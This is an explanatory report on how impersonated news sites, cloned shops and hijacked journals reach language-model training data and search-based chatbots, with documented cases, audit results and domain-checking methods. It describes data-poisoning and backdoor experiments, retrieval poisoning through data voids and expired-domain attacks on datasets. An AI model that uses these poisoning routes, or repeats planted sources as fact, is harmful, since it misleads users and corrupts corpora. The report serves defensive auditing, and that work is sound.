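# Keeping impersonated sources out of AI training data and search results

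## What an impersonated source is and how it enters a corpus

An impersonated source is a website or document that falsely presents itself as coming from a reputable publisher, or from a kind of publisher people trust. People have forged newspapers for a long time, and many forgeries are still aimed at human readers. Impersonated sources concern developers of language models because the training text comes mostly from the web, and because many assistants search the web before they answer a question.

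An invented case makes the path easier to follow. The Northport Courier, a city newspaper, publishes at northportcourier.example. Someone registers northportcourier-news.example, copies the Courier's layout, its logo and two hundred of its articles, and adds one article of their own, a story that the port authority forged the safety inspections of the harbour bridge. That story is false. Everything else on the site is true, which makes the site harder to catch. The new address is a lookalike domain, one that its owner chose because it resembles a real publisher's. (The endings .example and .test exist only for illustrations like this one.)

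### Into the training data

Developers first train a language model on a pretraining corpus, a very large collection of text. Many of these corpora draw most of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of fully open models, gives document counts for the main stages between the archive and the model, so we can trace the bridge story through that pipeline.

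A crawler first collects pages, largely by following links, so it may miss a new site for months if nobody links to it. Ettinger and colleagues used 104 Common Crawl snapshots, running to the end of 2024, which contained 252.6 billion documents. Text extraction then reduces each page to its words, removing the forged logo and copied layout that would deceive a human visitor. The page's address, which might have warned that visitor, is also lost unless the corpus builder stores it in a separate field.

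The next step applies rules that take little compute. The URL filter rejects pages from domains on a blocklist. Ettinger and colleagues used a blocklist of spam and adult sites, which would be unlikely to include a month-old fake newspaper. Other rules drop pages that are too short, too long, repetitive, or full of symbols or stock spam phrases, and a language classifier keeps only the English pages. An article in ordinary newspaper prose should pass all of these checks. These rules removed 84.6% of the documents.

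Deduplication, which finds identical or nearly identical documents and keeps only one or a few of them, cut the remaining 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. The fake site's bridge story stays because there is no copy of it anywhere else. The two hundred true articles also appear on the real Courier's site, and among near-copies Ettinger and colleagues kept whichever version the crawler had fetched last, which could easily be the fake site's.

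In this pipeline, quality scoring follows deduplication, though other builders order the steps differently. A quality classifier is a model that scores a text by its similarity to texts chosen as good, here chat and instruction data plus a set of plain-language explanations. The score doesn't depend on who published the text, but it affects how often the text appears in the training data. One sampling curve that Ettinger and colleagues give as an example drops the worst 40% of the material and includes the best 5% seven times, so a fluent forgery might appear more than once.

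How much false text gets through such a pipeline is a matter of its survival rate, the share of planted or known fakes that remain after a given stage. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured it for a neighbouring problem, comments that an outsider posts under other people's articles. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three chances:

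P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4%. They planted comments in stored copies of such pages, without touching any live site. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the pages passed the filters built for Olmo 3. Multiplying the three rates suggests that a planted comment could reach the training data through about 0.13% of crawled pages.

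That total does not apply to the fake Courier. An impersonator owns the page, so the first factor is replaced by the chance that a crawler finds the site, and extraction should keep an article's main text more often than a comment. The filter results are still relevant to the fake, because planting comments made little difference to whether a page passed. Pages with their natural comments passed at 7.2%, and Graf and colleagues do not treat the difference from the planted pages as significant. The filters removed most pages of both kinds for reasons other than falsehood.

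One surviving article may not change the model. Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text with a planted preference between rival firms, such as Boeing and Airbus. At the lowest dose, 0.001% of the tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), their largest model preferred the favoured name in 63.7% of test pairs, against 52.5% without the planted text. Later instruction training shrank the gap to 2.3 points. A thousand-token article in the 5.93 trillion tokens of the Olmo 3 mix would be a share about sixty thousand times smaller than that dose, and on this evidence it would have almost no effect. But in a 2025 study that Graf and colleagues cite, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor (a hidden response to a trigger) with as few as 250 documents, regardless of the model's size. The number of documents may matter more than their share. If so, a ring of fake papers with several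 hundred articles is much more worrying than a single clone, although implanting a backdoor is different from implanting a false belief.

### Into the search results

The second route, through a retrieval index, is shorter. A retrieval index is the store of documents a system searches when it answers a question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives the retrieved documents as context for its answer.

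During indexing, the system fetches the fake Courier's pages, usually cuts them into passages, and stores each passage in a searchable form. When a resident asks whether the harbour bridge passed its inspection, the system ranks the stored material by how well it matches the question, often with some allowance for the site's standing. There may be no competing pages about the bridge, whereas most questions about a national election would have thousands. A question on which little reliable material exists is a data void, and a poor source can rank first for it simply because there are few others. The system then selects the few paragraphs that will fit in the model's input, perhaps without the site's address or masthead. The model writes its answer from them and may well cite the Northport Courier.

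A single article that would have almost no effect in a corpus of trillions of tokens can determine an answer by itself as soon as the search index includes it.

The model itself may catch an impersonated source that earlier checks have missed. In a demonstration in *ClawTrap* (2026), the testers asked two models what was on bbc.com and replaced the returned page with a forged one. GPT-5-mini summarised the forged headlines as BBC news. GPT-5.4 answered that this was not the normal live BBC homepage, suggested that something had intercepted the connection, and proposed to fetch the BBC's news feed instead. The page was swapped in transit, so the address was genuine and the test shows little about lookalike domains. The BBC homepage is also very familiar, and a model that has seen little of the Northport Courier has less to compare a forgery with.

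### Reading an address from right to left

A reader can identify the fake Courier by reading its address from right to left. A domain name is a list of labels separated by dots. In English, the top-level domain, such as com, is on the far right (Hoffman and Fujiwara, 2024, *DNS Terminology*). Control starts there too. A registry runs the top-level domain and decides which names may exist under it. A registrant holds one of those names, usually through a registrar, the company that sells it. The registrant can then normally create any number of subdomains to the left of that name, or delegate them to someone else, without asking permission.

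The address https://northportcourier.example.readtoday.test/courier/bridge is deliberately misleading. It should be read from right to left, starting just before the first single slash.

| Part | In this address | Who decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Public suffix | test | The registry |
| Registrable domain | readtoday.test | The registrant, who must obtain it |
| Subdomains | northportcourier.example | The same registrant, freely |
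| Path | /courier/bridge | The same registrant, freely |

A reader who starts at the left of the URL sees the newspaper's whole address, but the site belongs to whoever registered readtoday.test. Chromium's *Guidelines for URL Display*, written for browser developers, treTreat the registrable domain as the part that normally matters for trust. They warn that a site fully controls its subdomains and path and may use them to misrepresent that domain. They add that even a correct domain does not guarantee the source over an unencrypted connection, since someone on the network may have altered the page.

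Software uses the Public Suffix List to find where the registrable domain begins. No algorithm can work this out, because each registry sets its own policy. The BBC's registrable domain, bbc.co.uk, has three labels because registrants buy names under co.uk. Mozilla volunteers maintain the list with submissions from registries. It also has a private section for companies that give subdomains to customers who have no reason to trust one another. Each subdomain of github.io can belong to a different user, so an allowlist (a list of the only domains admitted) that accepts everything under github.io accepts strangers' sites. The Public Suffix List changes a few times a week, so a pipeline that relies on a fixed copy will gradually become less accurate.

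Matching also has to compare whole labels, which are the parts of an address between the dots. Hoffman and Fujiwara point out that ooo.example.com is not a subdomain of oo.example.com, although the longer string ends with the shorter one. A filter that compares only the last characters of an address would accept notnorthportcourier.example as part of the Courier.

All this establishes who controls a page, but not that person's identity. In *ClaimMirage*, Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2026) distinguish two common ways of imitating a brand's name: misspelling it ("exampel" for "example") and adding a word to it, as the forger of the Courier did with "news". They also note that "official" in a domain name doesn't mean the brand has confirmed it, since whoever registers the name chooses the wording.

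### Four kinds of impersonation

The fake Courier is a cloned site, which copies the design, and often the articles, of one real site. Clones are the easiest kind to expose because they can be compared with the original. The fake Courier's registrable domain differs from the publisher's, and the bridge story does not appear on the publisher's own site.

An invented outlet doesn't copy a real one. Suppose the forger had launched the Northport Evening Ledger, with a weather box, school sports and a plausible masthead, in a city that never had such a paper. People call sites that pose as local news "pink slime", as in the title of *Exposing Pink Slime Journalism* (2025). There is no original to compare the Ledger with, and its web address does belong to it, so checking the address won't expose it. An investigator has to look for what an established newspaper would have, such as reporters whom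 someone has met, a legal owner, and mentions by others from before the domain existed. The investigator can also look for the same template and text on sister sites in other towns. None of these signs is conclusive, and a genuine start-up newsroom may also lack most of what an established paper would have.

The third kind takes over a real name. For example, a Northport weekly closes and lets its domain lapse, and a stranger registers it, restores the old look and resumes publication. Or the Courier forgets a subdomain that still points to a hosting service it no longer pays for, and someone else obtains that space. In both cases, readers have trusted the address for years, and link collections and allowlists already include it, so checking the name alone reveals nothing wrong. The evidence is in changes over time, such as a new registration date, a different server, a long silence followed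 by articles on unfamiliar subjects, or differences between archived copies and the current site. The risk to training data is practical because, as Graf and colleagues recount, Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker could buy expired domains to which published datasets still referred.

A forger can also impersonate a source without building a fake site. A blog at its own address might run the bridge story with the words "according to Reuters" when Reuters never reported it. Detecting this false attribution requires checking the named publisher's own records, because the blog's domain is genuine. Failing to find the report there is weaker evidence than a mismatched address, since agencies supply clients with some material that doesn't appear on their public sites. Text extraction removes logos, but it keeps "according to Reuters" because the phrase is part of the sentence,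 so the false attribution enters the corpus.

### Three neighbouring problems

Propaganda is not impersonation if it is published under the publisher's own name. When a state broadcaster publishes at its own web address, its documents have clear provenance, which is the evidence of who issued a document, when, and what has happened to it since. A corpus builder may want little of the broadcaster's output, but that is a judgement about the quality of a known source.

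Low-quality text is usually unintentional. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) separates training data that is naturally bad from data that somebody has poisoned on purpose. Data poisoning means placing content in training or retrieval data to change what a model says or does. An impersonated source is always deliberate, but it counts as poisoning only if its maker intended to influence a model. The damage to the corpus is the same with or without that intention, which is often the hardest thing for an auditor to establish.

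Graf and colleagues studied content planted on other people's pages. A comment under a genuine Courier article appears at a genuine address, so a domain check is correct to pass the page. Because the problem is inside the page, they propose fixing it there, for example by stripping comments during extraction or filtering them separately from the article.

### Taking the article out again

If the Courier discovers the clone and complains, the operator of a retrieval index can delete the page and its stored passages, clear any cached answers, and block the domain so that the next crawl does not bring the page back. A builder who relies on an outside search engine cannot delete the page there, but can filter the domain out of the results before they reach the model. Either response keeps the forgery out of the next answer about the bridge.

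A trained model has no such entry to delete, because training spreads a document's effect over the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Under the strict standard for removal that Yoon, Jun and No (2026) give in *Position*, the repaired model should be indistinguishable from one trained from the start without the data to be forgotten. They think large models can rarely meet this standard exactly. Retraining without that data meets it by definition, and Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, call this the straightforward but inefficient solution. Ettinger and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter thinking model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at the rental rate they assume, and few builders would pay that to remove the material about one bridge.

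It is easier to train the model to refuse the topic, or to filter its answers. Yoon and colleagues don't count either as unlearning, because refusal training mainly changes when the model declines to answer, and a filter leaves the weights unchanged. Paraphrasing a question or asking it in another language often brings back supposedly forgotten material, and in some of the studies they cite, a little further training does too.

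Triantafillou and colleagues stress that a model fully retrained without certain examples will still know whatever it learns from the remaining data. If eleven other sites repeated the bridge story, the builder has to find and delete their versions as well as the clone's article before training starts. That search is much harder if the corpus has no record of where each text came from.

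## Documented cases and how often they reached AI systems

Real counterparts of the fake Courier have existed for years, and investigators have described many of them in detail. Far fewer people have checked whether an AI system picked one up. Of those who did, some searched a crawl archive, some tested what a trained model could reproduce, and most asked chatbots questions and read the citations. These measurements aren't interchangeable, because a page can be in an archive without reaching a model, and a chatbot can cite a page to reject it.

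### Cloned newspapers and cloned shops

Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, put up copies of Le Monde, Der Spiegel and other European news sites at lookalike domains and filled them with articles that those papers never published. It targeted human readers, who would trust the familiar layout. The campaign also ran Reliable Russian News (RRN), a site that copied no newspaper. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), gives figures for RRN in Common Crawl but none for the cloned newspapers, so the clones have no published survival rate.

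Cloned shops, at least, are known to have reached AI systems. In June 2026 Ask Silver, a service that checks suspected scams, reported that ChatGPT was linking shoppers to copies of two British retailers, the shoe and handbag seller Russell & Bromley and the furnishings chain Dunelm. In TechSpot's retelling, someone who asked for popular Russell & Bromley bags could get a list of styles, prices and links. Some of the links led to clones that took the order, sent nothing and stole the payment details. The clones advertised discounts of up to 80%.

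Anna Jones of Ask Silver told the Guardian that someone might have "poisoned" the model behind ChatGPT. A ChatGPT spokesperson said that the company had removed the fraudulent sites from its search index and that users could report others through a form. If removing the sites was enough to stop the links, the clones had reached ChatGPT through search rather than through the model's training.

Jones also pointed out that Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and was absorbed by Next, which left customers searching for a shop that no longer had an official site. That may well explain one of the two clones, but Dunelm still sells through its own site, and ChatGPT linked to a clone of it too. Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* describes the same handbag query. Neither article gives the number of questions Ask Silver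 asked, so the case shows that ChatGPT can link to cloned sites but not how often it does.

### Invented local newspapers

John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who fled to Russia while facing charges of extortion and wiretapping, built one of the best-documented sets of invented outlets. By August 2024 he had 171 of them, with names such as Atlanta Beacon and Arizona Observer, according to AFP's *Pro-Russia 'news' sites spew incendiary US election falsehoods*. The network spread stories by repeating them across its sites. For example, an obscure site published a story claiming that Democrats were behind the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life, citing as proof a recording in which an AI-generated voice imitated Barack Obama. Dozens of Dougan's sites then ran what looked like machine-rewritten versions and cited the obscure site as their source, so a reader checking the story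 would have found many other sources with the same owner.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audited ten leading chatbots on the network's stories in 2024. Its analysts thought the chatbots should have detected the fraud, because the New York Times had covered Dougan on its front page the month before. One of the analysts also showed AFP that when she asked chatbots whether a former employee had exposed a secret Kyiv troll farm interfering in the 2024 election, one answered yes. This is weak evidence, because it is a single answer and the question already contained most of the story, which makes a yes more likely.

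NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (October 2026) is more useful because it gives the total number of sites examined. It covered 37 sites found by the digital security firm VisionHeight, all promoting candidates in the American midterm elections, mostly Democrats. Ten posed as local newspapers, each backing a different Democrat in a competitive House race. Another ten ran opinion pieces supporting the same ten candidates, five published roundups, and twelve covered one state each. The Kalamazoo Beacon, one of the false newspapers, had published sixteen articles, all about the candidate Sean McCann.

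Several signs point to a single operator. All 37 sites went up on September 15, and all but one were registered within eight minutes. For a while, the ten newspapers had the same description in their source code, which promised straight local news and, "once a content-sourcing workflow exists", community stories. NPR could not find out who runs the sites, and the campaign arm of the House Democrats denied involvement. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes what is probably the same network, with fake local news sites across 14 states.

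NPR's reporters asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search 37 questions, matching the number of sites in the network. ChatGPT cited at least one of the sites in 19 of its answers, often alongside reputable sources such as Ballotpedia, which tracks candidates. It cited a fake local newspaper in 17 of those answers and a site that claimed to cover a state's politics in the other two. When NPR asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT ranked McCann first for having the "Most detailed published affordability plan" and linked to the Beacon.

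Gemini cited the network in none of its answers, though it declined to answer seven of the questions. Neither the first page of Google search results nor Google's AI Overview included any of the sites. NPR ran each question only once, and a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. A second run might well change ChatGPT's count of 19 by several answers, but it would be unlikely to close the gap with Gemini's count of zero.

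Much of what the sites published may be accurate, since their articles linked to congressional voting records and mainstream news reports to support their claims. The sites deceived readers through their mastheads and by not disclosing who funded them, so a filter that checks claims against known facts would flag little.

The operator had also made the sites easy to collect. All of them explicitly allowed a long list of AI companies' crawlers, many articles were written as questions and answers, and every site had a plain-text file listing its articles for language models. Many real news organisations block those crawlers because they take content without providing revenue. If a crawler follows each site's rules, the resulting index could include the Kalamazoo Beacon but not Kalamazoo's actual newspapers.

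Republicans have a network of the same type. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* traced at least six state news sites to One Nation, a group that backs Senate Republicans, through disclosures in the sites' ads on Meta's platforms. One of them, the Alaska Navigator, has a domain registered on March 20, 2026, but carried an article dated January. The site's source code showed that a tool for generating dummy content had put the article there. An auditor who estimated the site's age from its oldest article instead of its registration date would think it was older than it is.

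### Taken-over names and false credits

A hijacked journal is a website that impersonates a genuine academic journal. A fraudster picks a journal, often a small one with a weak website or none, and builds a site using its title and its ISSN, the serial number that identifies a periodical. Sometimes the fraudster registers a domain that the real journal let lapse. The fraudster then charges researchers to publish and posts their papers with little or no review.

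Scopus, Elsevier's large scholarly database, has listed articles from hijacked journals under the genuine journals' names. This mistake is easy to make because the database has already vetted the journal, and the new articles arrive under its correct title and serial number. A corpus builder or search system that treats a database listing as proof of origin repeats the mistake, and the papers it accepts look better documented than almost anything else on the web. The listings don't show how many of these papers end up in a training corpus.

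A false attribution can also reach a chatbot's answer. In July 2026, for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to a report by the French magazine Le Point, but the magazine never ran that report. A network of pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had circulated a video that imitated Le Point. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no confirmation from either government. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, doubted that a caveat does much good after so much repetition of the false story.

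### What Common Crawl had stored

DFRLab's audit starts with the Common Crawl archive and focuses mainly on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of articles with the help of AI tools. The archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes part of the increase to the site's directory of its own pages, which makes it quick to crawl in bulk. It also suspects that the crawler had begun to rate the domain as more valuable.

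The thousandfold increase is an alarming trend, but the total is still tiny. A single Common Crawl release has roughly two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 had appeared in one release, they would have made up 0.002% of it. DFRLab nevertheless expects them to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, especially in languages other than English, where there is less training text to outweigh them. The audit has no measurements to support this forecast, but it is reasonable for obscure subjects, since 40,000 pages could be a large share of everything written about a minor Kremlin talking point. The corpus behind Olmo 3 stopped at the end of 2024, when Common Crawl had only begun to collect these pages in quantity, so models trained on later snapshots are at greater risk.

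Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages of Doppelganger's RRN site throughout 2023. Such totals can include the same article more than once. DFRLab found that Common Crawl had archived one article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, at least 17 times in a single year.

Page counts can also mislead when archived pages contain no article text, as happened with Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under new names. Google's threat intelligence group described the network in 2024. Common Crawl had archived many of its sites, but most of the pages use JavaScript to assemble their text in the visitor's browser, and Common Crawl's bot saves the raw page without running scripts. DFRLab's researchers found no article text in any of the archived pages they spot-checked. Press releases on the same domains didn't depend on scripts, so their text survived.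 An audit that counted addresses would have reported a heavy Chinese presence consisting largely of pages without article text. Counting the words that remain after extraction is safer. The sites' use of JavaScript kept these articles out of the archive only by accident, and a different crawler or a redesign of the sites would end that protection.

### What a failed reproduction test shows

DFRLab then tested whether a model had learned any of the archived text. The researchers used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. A base model has not been trained as a conversational assistant and just continues whatever text it receives. They gave it the opening sentence of a known article and compared its continuation with the original.

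The model completed a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model also nearly reproduced a press release, hosted on Glassbridge domains, in which the Chinese state channel CGTN announced a documentary on the Iraq war, and it gave the phone numbers of firms linked to Glassbridge. The researchers could not get it to reproduce any RRN articles, and they concluded that archiving by Common Crawl does not guarantee that a model takes in a text. They could not test Pravda because the model's knowledge ends in December 2023 and the network produced most of its material later.

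A success in this test is much more informative than a failure. A model is very unlikely to reproduce several paragraphs of an article by chance, so a close match is strong evidence that the training data contained the text. It doesn't show which copy was used, since Meta could have taken the RT article from another site that had republished it. A model that can recite an article when given its first sentence also won't necessarily assert the article's claims when asked a question.

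A model's failure to recite RRN's pages has at least three possible causes. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, Meta's crawl may never have included them, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. The third is quite likely for any ordinary article, because language models mostly recite text that appeared many times in their training data.

Some invented numbers make the problem plain. Suppose a model can recite 2% of the articles that it saw only once or twice in training. An auditor tries 50 articles from a fake site, all of which really were in the training data. If each attempt is independent, the chance that all 50 fail is

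0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

So more than a third of the time, the auditor would find no recited articles even if all of them were in the training data. With 200 articles, the chance of finding none falls below 2%, so that result would be some evidence that the articles were missing. DFRLab doesn't report how many RRN articles it tried or how often the model recited comparable genuine articles. The missing recitation rate is the more serious gap. An auditor could fill it by running the same test on real articles from small news sites, published in the same year and archived about as often. If the model recited a tenth of those and none of the fakes, the fakes had probably been filtered out.

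Text can also influence a model that cannot recite it. In the Graf experiments, the small models' preferences shifted, and showing this did not require them to quote the planted text. The reproduction test is meant for outsiders who have the model but not its training data, since a builder who still has the corpus can search it directly.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network mostly republishes pro-Kremlin material in bulk at its own web addresses, which isn't impersonation. It is included here because researchers have measured its reach into chatbots more thoroughly than that of any cloned site, and because they disagree about what their measurements show.

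In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard treated this as a sign of "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with falsehoods so that language models will learn or retrieve them. The network published about 3.6 million items in 2024, according to NewsGuard figures cited in Mezha's *ChatGPT, Meta AI та інші чат-боти брешуть вдвічі частіше*.

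*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a research note in the Harvard Misinformation Review, disputes both the 33% figure and the explanation for it. NewsGuard had not released its full set of prompts or its scoring rules. According to the note, the prompts were obscure and designed to get past safety filters, and the 33% counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it, which would mean that some of the counted answers handled the claim correctly.

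The researchers ran their own test on April 22, 2025. They gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Separately, 34 answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four of those used the citation to back a false claim.

Their case for data voids rests on which prompts produced the citations. Successful grooming, they argue, should make Pravda turn up across all sorts of questions. If the cause is a shortage of other sources, Pravda should appear mainly where nobody else has written. Five of the 13 prompts came from NewsGuard's report, five closely followed very specific claims found only in Pravda stories, and three concerned broad falsehoods that reputable outlets had already debunked. Each prompt produced 32 answers, so the citations can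 be set against the number of chances:

| Type of prompt | Answers | Answers citing Pravda | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 | 9% |
| Matched to specific Pravda stories | 160 | 20 | 13% |
| Broad and widely debunked | 96 | 0 | 0% |

The pattern fits the data-void account well, but it comes from only 13 prompts. Asking each one 32 times is a good test of how consistent the chatbots are, but it provides little evidence about other questions. Nearly all the citations also came from one product, Copilot. If it had produced all 34, they would make up a third of its 104 answers, compared with 8% across all the chatbots. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, more than any other chatbot, with few or no links to Pravda. Counting citations to the network would have missed most of those errors.

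The two explanations are also less opposed than the note's title suggests. A network can fill a void on purpose, or create one by inventing an event that no reputable outlet has any reason to cover. The researchers grant that someone may create a void artificially and say they cannot rule out other mechanisms. Their results do count against the idea that Pravda had changed how chatbots answer questions in general by the spring of 2025. Timing may partly explain this. Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English pages in November 2024, so chatbots tested five months later had little chance to learn them from that archive. The test mainly measures retrieval, and the effect of the 40,000 pages on later models is still unknown.

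NPR's October investigation also complicates the data-void account. Coverage of the candidates was thin, and ChatGPT cited the false sites in about half its answers about House races. For five Michigan city council candidates, about whom there is presumably even less to read, it cited the Wolverine State Report every time. These results fit the data-void account, but Gemini faced the same shortage and cited the network for none of the 37 questions. Even when good sources are scarce, a search system still has to decide whether to use a poor one. Gemini's seven refusals suggest that one drawback of being selective is answering fewer questions.

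### The retests of 2026

In July 2026, NPR worked with NewsGuard to test how six chatbots responded to foreign propaganda. They turned each of 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran into two questions, a neutral one (did this happen?) and a leading one that assumed the story was true (why did this happen?). On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it correctly somewhere in the body and reach the right conclusion. Any other answer counted as a failure or as muddled.

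NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search, which few other studies have done. For this comparison, it counted an answer as a failure only if it never challenged the false story, and a search only if every relevant link on the first page of results repeated it. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often, and when Microsoft Bing's summaries appeared, they failed to debunk the story most of the time. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use, and that many of the supposed failures gave useful context. More relevant to source selection, NPR found that state-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a narrative than when it succeeded.

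In October 2026, the Global Disinformation Index's (GDI) *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* reported much worse results. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of its 128. GDI had chosen topics on which it could show that a data void existed, and it started from the hypothesis that a regularly updated list of excluded sites might be a solution.

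| Test | Questions | What counted against the chatbot | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | The Pravda network's false claims, full set unpublished | Repeating the claim, under unpublished scoring rules | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13 prompts, ten of them narrow | Confirming a known false claim | 5% |
| NPR with NewsGuard, July 2026 | 30 questions on 15 state-backed narratives | Anything short of a full debunking | About 25% |
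| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with a known data void | Repeating a contested or false claim | 70% and 71% |

These percentages don't form a trend, because each has a different denominator and counts a different kind of failure. Claude's results show how much the choice of questions can change a score. In NewsGuard's general audit of 2025, as Mezha reports it, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers, the best result of ten chatbots. GDI's 70% is for a newer Claude model, but GDI chose topics on which little better material was available, so the higher figure is not good evidence that Claude became more likely to repeat false claims in a year.

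In the same NewsGuard audit, the ten chatbots together repeated false claims 35% of the time in 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, and this increase is probably real. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard attributed it to web search. The older chatbots had often declined to answer or cited a data cutoff, whereas the newer ones searched the web and relied on what they found.

The Harvard note and NPR's July test used only English prompts. NPR cites a study in Nature in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when researchers asked in Chinese. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. An English-language score is therefore a poor guide to how a chatbot answers questions in Russian or Chinese.

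Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often people ask chatbots about poorly covered topics, and the Harvard researchers suggest that the companies publish aggregated data on what people ask. The researchers think the problem is rare under normal conditions, since someone has to ask something very specific about such a topic and the chatbot's safeguards then have to fail. They are probably right in the case of Kremlin stories about laboratories in Armenia. But a city council candidate's positions are also poorly covered, and voters' questions about them are not rare in the weeks before an election.

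## Checking whether a domain belongs to the publisher it claims

A corpus builder can catch many clones of well-known newspapers without reading the articles, by checking web addresses against a list of publishers and the registrable domains they actually use. Someone has to compile that list by hand because the domains follow no rule. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung publishes at faz.net, not under Germany's .de, and Neues Deutschland uses nd-aktuell.de.

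The Doppelganger clones make a good test of the method because investigators have published their addresses. Qurium's *Under the hood of a Doppelgänger*, a forensic investigation from 2022 done with the non-profit EU DisinfoLab, lists more than 50 of them. (The brackets in an address such as spiegel[.]ltd stop it from turning into a working link.)

### Comparing the names

The first step is to use the Public Suffix List to reduce the address to its registrable domain. The clone address www-spiegel-de.spiegel[.]fun begins with Der Spiegel's real address, with hyphens in place of dots. Its registrable domain is spiegel[.]fun, which is not on any list of Der Spiegel's domains.

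Source-checking software needs to read both the official-registry and private sections of the Public Suffix List, because the registrable domain it returns can depend on the private section. Mozilla gives CentralNic, which sells names under its domain eu.com, as an example of a company in the private section. ICANN's *The Public Suffix List* (2020), a guide from the body that coordinates domain names, notes that some applications use only the section for official registries. For the clone bild[.]eu.com, those applications would return eu.com as the registrable domain. A builder who then blocked eu.com would also block all of CentralNic's other customers there, and one who trusted it would let the clone in.

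The domain name system stores letters outside the English alphabet in a coded form called Punycode, in which müller.de becomes xn--mller-kva.de. The software should decode such names before comparing them, because a Cyrillic "о" looks the same as a Latin "o" but is a different character. A Unicode Consortium technical standard defines a "skeleton" for each name to catch such lookalikes. To build it, the software splits accented letters into letter and accent, deletes invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with a standard lookalike (the digit 1 becomes the letter l), and splits the accents again. Two names are confusable if their skeletons are identical.

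The method can produce false matches because it treats any two characters that share a lookalike as the same. The skeletons also change between versions of Unicode, so a builder who stores them has to recompute them after an upgrade. All the Doppelganger addresses on Qurium's list use plain English letters, so this step would have caught none of them.

Edit distance catches misspellings. The usual measure, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one name into another. In blld[.]live, an "l" replaces the "i" of Bild, so the distance is 1. The threshold should depend on the length of the name, because one changed letter in a twelve-letter name like "sueddeutsche" is very likely a misspelling, while one change to a four-letter name like "bild" can produce an unrelated word. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation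 Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026), an analysis of domain records, includes build[.]vip and build[.]ws among the imitations of Bild, but most other domains called "build" probably have nothing to do with the newspaper.

The forger behind spiegel[.]ltd spelled the name correctly and changed only the ending, so the edit distance is zero and a tool that looks only for misspellings would miss it. The software needs a separate rule that flags a known publisher's name under any ending the publisher doesn't use. It should also remove hyphens and common additions such as "news", "today" or "com" and compare again, which exposes fox-news[.]top, theguardian-com[.]com and the invented northportcourier-news.example.

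Qurium's list gives the authentic domains of ten publishers alongside 39 imitations. If eu.com and co.com count as endings, 28 of the 39 have the publisher's exact name with a different ending, and the other 11 are a single edit away. Checking for these two patterns would have caught all 39. This somewhat overstates how well the checks work, because Qurium found many of the domains by searching for more like the ones it already had. A clone at an unrelated address would have been less likely to make the list.

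### When a matching name is innocent

A similar domain name doesn't prove impersonation. Welch (2025), in *Training Large Language Models for Advanced Typosquatting Detection*, trained a model to spot imitation domains, and it flagged duke-energy.com, Duke Energy's real address. The company's own name looks like a brand with a word added.

EU DisinfoLab (2024) gives publishers three conditions to check before they file a complaint. The domain must be identical or confusingly similar to a registered trademark, the registrant must have no legitimate interest in the name, and the registrant must have registered it and be using it in bad faith, for example to copy another site. A shop that sells mirrors may well have a right to a domain containing "mirror", even though a newspaper has that name. Only the first condition is about spelling, so an automated comparison of domain names with trademarks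 can find candidates but can't settle the other two conditions.

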